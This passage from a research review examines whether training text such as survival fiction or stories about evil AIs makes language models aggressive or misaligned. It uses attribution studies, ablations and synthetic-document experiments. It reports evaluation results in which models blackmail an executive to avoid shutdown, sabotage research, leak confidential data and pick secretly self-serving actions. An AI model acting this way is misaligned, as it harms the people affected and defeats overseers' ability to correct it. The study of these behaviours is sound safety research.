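The scores predicted the direction of both changes, even though every example was bad advice. A classifier that rated how harmful the examples were did worse. But removing the most influential fifth reduced the misalignment only slightly, because the other examples were enough to cause it. Likewise, if a developer removed the most influential survival stories and attacks fell only slightly, the remaining stories could still be causing the rest.

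The scores did not transfer well from one model to another. For career and educational advice, the correlation between two models' rankings was sometimes negative, and for car advice it was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. The correlation between two runs of the same model was 0.75 to 0.85. Tracing an attack by OLMo would therefore reveal little about why GPT-4o attacked. Paulo and colleagues also could not explain what made an example influential. Confident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but this accounted for only part of the ranking.

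#### Different methods, different documents

The choice of attribution method can matter as much as the choice of model. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, similarity of meaning as measured by a separate model, or shared words. Different kinds of methods ranked documents very differently, and rankings based on gradients had a negligible correlation with those based on meaning.

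Methods that count shared words often picked out examples with the same prompt template. This is a particular risk for text games because their prompts repeat the same headings every turn. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. They did not test ranking by a single feature, as in the Vetter study, so it is unknown how well that method agrees with influence functions.

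Adding up scores for a whole class of documents is also risky. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the sum need not equal the effect of removing the documents together. If a thousand stories teach a model the same thing, removing all of them could change it a lot even though removing any one changes almost nothing.

Coalson and colleagues studied toxic language in a small model. Removing the most influential tenth of the training documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%, because the influence scores had picked out common function words and odd tokens in harmless text as well as toxic passages. When the researchers subtracted the gradient for non-toxic answers and penalised only the influential tokens, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. A comparison answer can therefore make attribution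 far more useful. For an attack in a game, the obvious comparison is a peaceful move.

### Attributing a single attack

A study of this kind would need a model that attacks and whose training data are public. OLMo's training data are public, and researchers could test whether it attacks by placing two OLMo agents on a grid without food.

Once an agent attacks, the researchers would write a matched peaceful move for the same turn. "Attack: none" is a poor match for "Attack: 7", because one contains a word and the other a number, and the scores might reflect only that. A better match is to share energy with neighbour 7, so that both moves name the same agent. The influence of each document is then the difference between its influence on the two moves, a formula that Sindlinger and colleagues used for their sentence pairs:

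ΔI(z) = I(z, attack) − I(z, share)

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Document | Influence on attacking | Influence on sharing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story of a castaway who kills for food | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Manual for a grid simulation | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Guide to a cooperative game | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.03 |

The manual has the highest influence on the attack, but only because it helps the model fill in the form. Once the comparison removes the manual, the castaway story has the highest influence.

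The agent's written thoughts make it harder to trace an attack to training documents. Once a model has written that attacking is the only way to survive, the attack may be almost certain, and the most influential documents may be those that taught it to act on what it has written. The researchers should therefore trace the thoughts as well, or have the model move without writing any. They should also repeat the analysis over many attacks, because a single move may reflect an accident of wording.

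#### Three classes of document

Before looking at any scores, the researchers would sort a large sample of the training data into classes based on the competing explanations: survival fiction, game walkthroughs, strategy writing (such as game theory textbooks and military manuals) and everything else. They would then compare the average difference score across classes, using documents of similar length.

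High scores for survival fiction would support the genre explanation, especially if stories in which hungry people share food scored low. High scores for strategy writing would favour the goal explanation, although they would also mean the model had learned its strategy from text. High scores for walkthroughs would be the hardest result to interpret, since they would fit both explanations. If no class scored much higher than the others, the cause might be a general ability to plan, which influence functions would probably not detect.

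Changing the payoffs would make the test sharper. The researchers could run the same turn twice, once with the attacker gaining its victim's energy and once with the attacker gaining nothing. Instead of tracing the attack itself, they would trace how much the reward changes it:

f = log-odds of attacking when it pays − log-odds of attacking when it does not

Documents with a high influence on this quantity taught the model to attack for gain. If survival fiction had a high influence on the attack itself but almost none on this quantity, it would be making the model violent regardless of the reward, as the genre explanation predicts. If strategy writing had a high influence on this quantity, the model would have learned from it to treat violence as a means to an end.

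The researchers would also need to rule out false leads. Survival fiction might score high on almost any first-person text, so they could run the same analysis on a harmless pair of moves, such as going north or south. They could also check whether the highest-scoring documents activate features for violence or desperation. Agreement between the two methods would be more convincing than either alone, because rankings can differ so much.

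Post-training is the largest gap in this tracing work. The plea not to be shut down came from a finished assistant, but Grosse and colleagues traced it only in pretrained models. They could identify passages that helped make such a reply possible, but not why the assistant gave that reply instead of another. Likewise, a castaway story might make a model capable of writing an attack, while later rewards for winning make it likely to do so. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so there may be no human document to find. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) is about the limits of attribution in this kind of training. If the base model also attacks, researchers could avoid part of the problem by tracing the same attack there and then retraining that model without the highest-scoring class of documents.

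## Removing and adding stories in training

A data ablation compares two models trained identically except for one class of documents. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open collection of training text, explains that if the architecture and training procedure stay the same, a difference in results must come from the data. Ablation is therefore the most direct test of whether stories cause aggression, whereas data attribution only estimates the effect of removing or adding them.

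Removing or adding stories is expensive because researchers have to pretrain a new model for every change. In the main study of this kind, each model took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about $35,000 at $1.75 an hour. That study varied text about AI and measured answers to dilemmas, so it did not test whether survival fiction leads models to attack in games.

### Four models with different reading about AI

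In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models. All four trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining. The first model had ordinary data, and the second had data with most text about AI removed. The third had ordinary data plus about 1% machine-written documents in which AIs behaved badly, and the fourth had ordinary data plus a similar share in which they behaved well. Both sets of documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots.

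The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each posing a dilemma with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The misaligned action would usually help an AI with almost any goal, for example by keeping it running or giving it more resources. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. The added documents described situations like those in the article questions, but the researchers wrote none for the textbook questions, so those questions show whether an effect carries over to new situations.

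The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the last column, the models had also gone through post-training and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
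| Misaligned AIs added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Removing text about AI made the model choose the misaligned action less often, as the genre explanation predicts for stories about AI. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, which extended to the textbook questions. Bad examples spread throughout training raised the rate of misaligned choices only on the article questions. When Tice and colleagues added them only in midtraining, the rate rose by about 20 percentage points on both sets of questions, and it rose further when the examples came in the last 1% of training. Documents about misaligned AIs can therefore make a model choose worse actions, but the effect depends heavily on when in training they appear.

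#### What the filter removed

The filter used a word list to remove any document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models", or that combined a word like "robot" with a negative one like "kills" or "dangerous". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The researchers accepted losing harmless text in order to miss as little of the targeted text as possible. Technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" were among the most common triggers, and one removed document was a news report about a public discussion of military ethics.

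The drop from 45% to 31% therefore cannot be attributed only to removing stories about evil AI. The loss of safety essays, technical articles or news could also have caused it. Tice and colleagues replaced the removed documents by repeating others from the remaining data, so both models were trained on the same amount of text. But they did not train a model with 9.3% of unrelated text removed, which would have shown how much losing that much variety changes the answers by itself.

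The filtered model may also have learned little about how an AI behaves. On a separate personality test, it scored higher than the ordinary model on traits such as psychopathy, and the researchers think its answers were closer to chance. The scores suggest that removing the text did not make the model kinder in general. Answering closer to chance would not explain its low rate on the dilemmas, though, because chance would give 50% there.

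The researchers trained only one model for each condition, and their error bars show variation across eight prompt wordings, not between training runs. The rise from 45% to 51% could therefore be due to variation between training runs, though the fall from 45% to 9% is probably too large for that.

#### A surprise after post-training

Post-training reduced the benefit of filtering from 14 points to 6. After post-training, the model whose training had included text about misaligned AIs throughout also had a lower rate than the ordinary model, 21% compared with 34%. On the textbook questions, the rates were 14.5% and 31%.

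Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that learns early what bad behaviour looks like is easier to train out of that behaviour. This may be right, but it does not explain why bad examples in midtraining left the rate at 42% after the same post-training. The researchers also could not explain why the first model's rate fell during midtraining, while it was still being trained on bad examples. Training on text about misaligned AIs appeared to make the finished assistants safer but the base models less safe, so an ablation that tested only one kind would have missed this difference.

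Ordinary post-training can also produce low rates of misaligned choices without any change to the training text about AI. OLMo 2 7B, an open model of similar size trained without these added documents, chose the misaligned action 8% of the time under the same instruction. It differs from the four models in many other ways, so the comparison is only rough.

Pretraining text might also affect how a model responds to later training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this with artificial data. When the share of misaligned examples in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%, the effects of narrow bad training spread about twice as widely on the hardest task (from 7% to 15%), but there was little change on the easiest. Tice and colleagues looked for a similar effect by fine-tuning their four models on bad medical, financial and sports advice. All four became broadly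 misaligned, including the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs.

### Claude and the dramatic story

Anthropic has tested how stories affect a much stronger model, using a version of the blackmail test from its steering experiments. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The rates may be similar because the models were trained on similar web text, or because they all faced the same threat and had the same means of stopping it.

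Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, consider three possible causes of the blackmail. Training for good behaviour might have rewarded it by accident, training for ability might have had bad side effects, or safety training might have left gaps in which Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the last explanation. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while in the test Claude acted on its own with tools. They think Claude "views the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story" and does what it expects an AI in such a story to do.

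Their evidence includes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave it a name other than Claude. Incentives alone can't easily explain this, because a new name doesn't change what the model can gain or do. The result suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour to a character called Claude. It is weaker evidence of where the bad behaviour came from, and the model still misbehaved fairly often when it was called Claude.

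The researchers then tried to change how the model predicted AIs would behave. They used synthetic document training, which further trains a base model on machine-written texts that resemble pretraining data. The texts were 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. None of the stories was written to target blackmail or the other tests. A model trained on them before brief chat training misbehaved significantly less often than one given only the chat training. With a larger set of stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

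Another experiment used about 12,000 stories in which characters set boundaries or stayed calm in difficult conversations, with narration of their thoughts. Adding these stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

Tice and colleagues had less success with fiction. Public-domain novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much worse than documents about the kinds of dilemma in the test. Much of a novel is scenery and plot, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model may not be able to apply a lesson from a story about a raft on the Mississippi to a situation in a data centre. Anthropic's models were more capable, and its stories followed the constitution and often explained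 the character's reasons.

### Does the cure reveal the cause?

Anthropic's public explanation was that Claude had learned to blackmail from text that portrays AI as evil. The results from adding stories about good AIs support part of this claim, because they show that training text about AIs can change what a model does under threat, but they do not show that stories about evil AIs caused the blackmail. As with steering, only removing those stories from the training text can test whether the behaviour depended on them.

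Tice and colleagues also added good examples to data from which they had already removed most text about AI. Misaligned choices fell from 31% to 4% on the article questions and from 22% to 4% on the textbook questions. The filter had already removed most of the bad stories, so the good examples did more than offset them.

Other changes to training also reduced Claude's misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. Average misbehaviour on three tests fell from 22% to about 1%. Adding tool descriptions to chat-based safety training also helped, even though the model never needed the tools. Because such different changes all helped, the success of any one of them doesn't show whether Claude blackmailed people because of science fiction, too little ethical advice in its training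 or too few tool descriptions.

The case against the other two causes is also incomplete. The researchers ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller model and found that its behaviour kept improving, which they take as a sign that later training was not the problem. But they used only training tasks meant to make the model harmless, so their result is weak evidence about training that rewards a model for finishing difficult work, which might teach it to get rid of obstacles.

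The model's written reasoning does not show the source of its behavior either. In one example, it wrote that being shut down "would end my ability" to serve its assigned goal, an argument it could have learned from stories about employees who fight dismissal. A filter that removes text about AI would leave those stories in the training data.

To test Anthropic's claim directly, researchers could pretrain a Claude model without fiction about evil AIs, give it the usual post-training and run the blackmail test. Anthropic has not published such an experiment. Similarly, if a developer stopped attacks in text games by adding stories in which starving people share their food, the result would be useful, but the attacks might still have come from something other than stories in the training text.

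### How easily later training overrides documents

Synthetic documents can also determine which of two motives a model learns from the same behaviour. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. One version of a model was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter, and another on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. A control version was trained on the same amount of unrelated text. All three were then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice.

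Once the researchers made the two motives conflict, the model trained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model trained on text about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. A survival game is ambiguous in the same way when killing both suits the story and wins the game. The text a model was trained on might determine whether it learns to kill because characters do or because killing wins the game.

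The effect was fragile. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that clearly favoured profit, the first model followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%. It also became much more sensitive to price, abandoning the charter more often as following it became more expensive. In conversation it still recited and endorsed the charter about as much as before. A few rewarded kills in post-training could likewise outweigh a large body of peaceful stories, and asking the model about its values would not reveal the change.

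Other experiments give mixed results on how long such effects last:

- Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small Llama model on about 3,000 documents that linked good AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated training.
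- *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used documents to teach a model that cheating for reward was compatible with being well behaved. The model defended this belief even in debate. The belief still did not stop it from becoming broadly misaligned once it learned to cheat, although a prompt with a similar message did.
- Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about the constitution survived reinforcement learning. Their later training pushed in the same direction as the documents, which may be why.

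Baines and colleagues also cite work at OpenAI in which the effects tended to disappear when models were trained to reason. If so, a lack of attacks after post-training would be weak evidence that adding violent survival stories to a model's training text is harmless.

### Removing the violence but keeping the rest

Developers might prefer to cut only the violent acts out of game transcripts. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) tested this kind of filter on machine-written records of AI agents using software tools. In some records, an agent harmed another program, for example by terminating it or lowering its priority so it ran more slowly. These acts are closer to aggression in a text game than most of what the other studies removed.

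Dixit trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 records each, then put the models in an office scenario where they could leak confidential information.

| Training records | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Records with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same records with harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Records written without harmful actions | 15.5% |
| A public set of tool-use examples | 7.3% |

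Deleting the harmful actions made almost no difference. Records that were harmless from the start led to fewer leaks, so the prompt for harmful behaviour had left some trace in the rest of the text. Dixit did not identify the trace, which might be in the order of the steps or the choice of tools. The leak rate also depended on which model wrote the records. Harmless records by Gemini 2.5 Flash led to leaks in 15.5% of runs, compared with 11.0% for those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

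These results come from one model and one main scenario with a single prompt. Blackmail stayed below 3% in every version, and none of the models schemed in a separate set of tests. It is also unclear whether human writing would have the same effect. One model, given one instruction, wrote all the harmful records, so they may share a pattern, whereas writing by thousands of novelists would contain many different ones.

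Cutting only the killing from a survival story may leave the hunger, the suspicion and the last tin of food, and a model may be able to infer the missing scene. An ablation should therefore remove whole documents, including reviews, plot summaries and fan discussions of the same stories, because a model can learn the plot from those just as well as from the stories themselves.

### The missing experiment

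No published study appears to have removed survival fiction or game text from a language model's pretraining and then counted attacks in a game. GALAD, the agent that learned from reweighted game transcripts, came closest. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) tested the effect of fiction as a whole by comparing two versions of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. One was trained on Wikipedia and the other on Wikipedia and novels. Adding novels made the model better at predicting words such as "you" and "could", even in Wikipedia articles. This shows that a model learns something about people from fiction that it does not learn from an encyclopedia, but BERT does not play games and the study did not measure behaviour.

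An ablation for text games would need at least four versions of a model: one trained on all the data, one without survival fiction, one without walkthroughs and transcripts, and one with an equal amount of other fiction removed, such as romances and family sagas. Tice and colleagues lacked this last version, which serves as a control. Each version should be trained on the same total amount of text. The text to remove should be chosen by a classifier applied to whole documents, since a list of words like "starving" and "knife" would also catch famine reports and recipes.

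Each version would then play the two-agent game with no food, both with and without a reward for attacking. The researchers would also have it gather food alone, to check that it could still play. The figures below are invented.

| Text removed | Attacks when they pay | Attacks when they do not | Food gathered alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 30% | 100 |
| Survival fiction | 20% | 10% | 98 |
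| Other fiction | 38% | 29% | 97 |
| Walkthroughs and transcripts | 24% | 19% | 55 |

In this example, removing survival fiction lowers the attack rate by 18 or 19 points more than removing other fiction does, and the model plays about as well as before. The genre explanation predicts this result. The attack rate is still 10 points higher when the game rewards attacks, so the model also responds to the reward. The version without walkthroughs attacks less too, but it plays poorly and may attack less only because it failed to work out what attacking does.

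The check on skill is essential if researchers try a method that takes less compute, such as machine unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget a class of text. After unlearning, a model might make fewer deliberate attacks only because it can no longer understand its prompt. *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) tested unlearning on many kinds of data. After unlearning books, a model scored 0.03 on ReCoRD, a reading comprehension test, compared with 32.19 after unlearning scientific papers. Unlearning code in the language C also lowered the score to 1.59, so the method can do damage that has little to do with what the text taught.

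#### What it would cost

Training four versions three times each would take about 240,000 H100 hours and cost about $420,000 at Tice and colleagues' prices. A thousand games with one model would measure that model's attack rate precisely, but repeated training runs are needed to show how much the rate depends on the order of the training data.

Smaller models would be cheaper. *Dolma* used models with 1.2 billion parameters for its ablations. Training cost grows roughly in proportion to a model's size, so a run on the same amount of text would cost about $6,000. A model that small would probably be a poor player, but researchers could give it a scene and compare the probabilities of two prepared endings:

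preference for attack = average log-probability per token of the attack − average log-probability per token of sharing

Brazilek and Dunn (*Assert, don't describe*, 2026) used this kind of score to study writing about animals. They wrote pairs of short passages that differed in one feature, such as whether the text told a story or how severe the harm was. They trained small models on 100 passages of each kind, with five runs per version. Both models favoured animal welfare more after training on stories than after training on static descriptions, though the effect was much weaker in the larger model.

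Passages with severe harm also made both models favour animal welfare more. Training on accounts of cruelty does not necessarily make a model cruel, and a castaway novel that presents a killing as horrific might make attacks less likely. Brazilek and Dunn's method could test this with pairs of survival stories that present the same killing as a triumph in one story and a disgrace in the other. The pairs should come from human writers or several models, because Dixit's results suggest that a single model could leave its own trace in every story.

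If attacks fell in the full ablation, the researchers could add the removed survival fiction back at the very end of pretraining. Tice and colleagues needed only 1 billion extra tokens for a similar late stage, compared with 550 billion for the rest of pretraining. If the attacks returned after this stage, but not after training on the same amount of other fiction, it would be hard to attribute them to anything but the survival stories.
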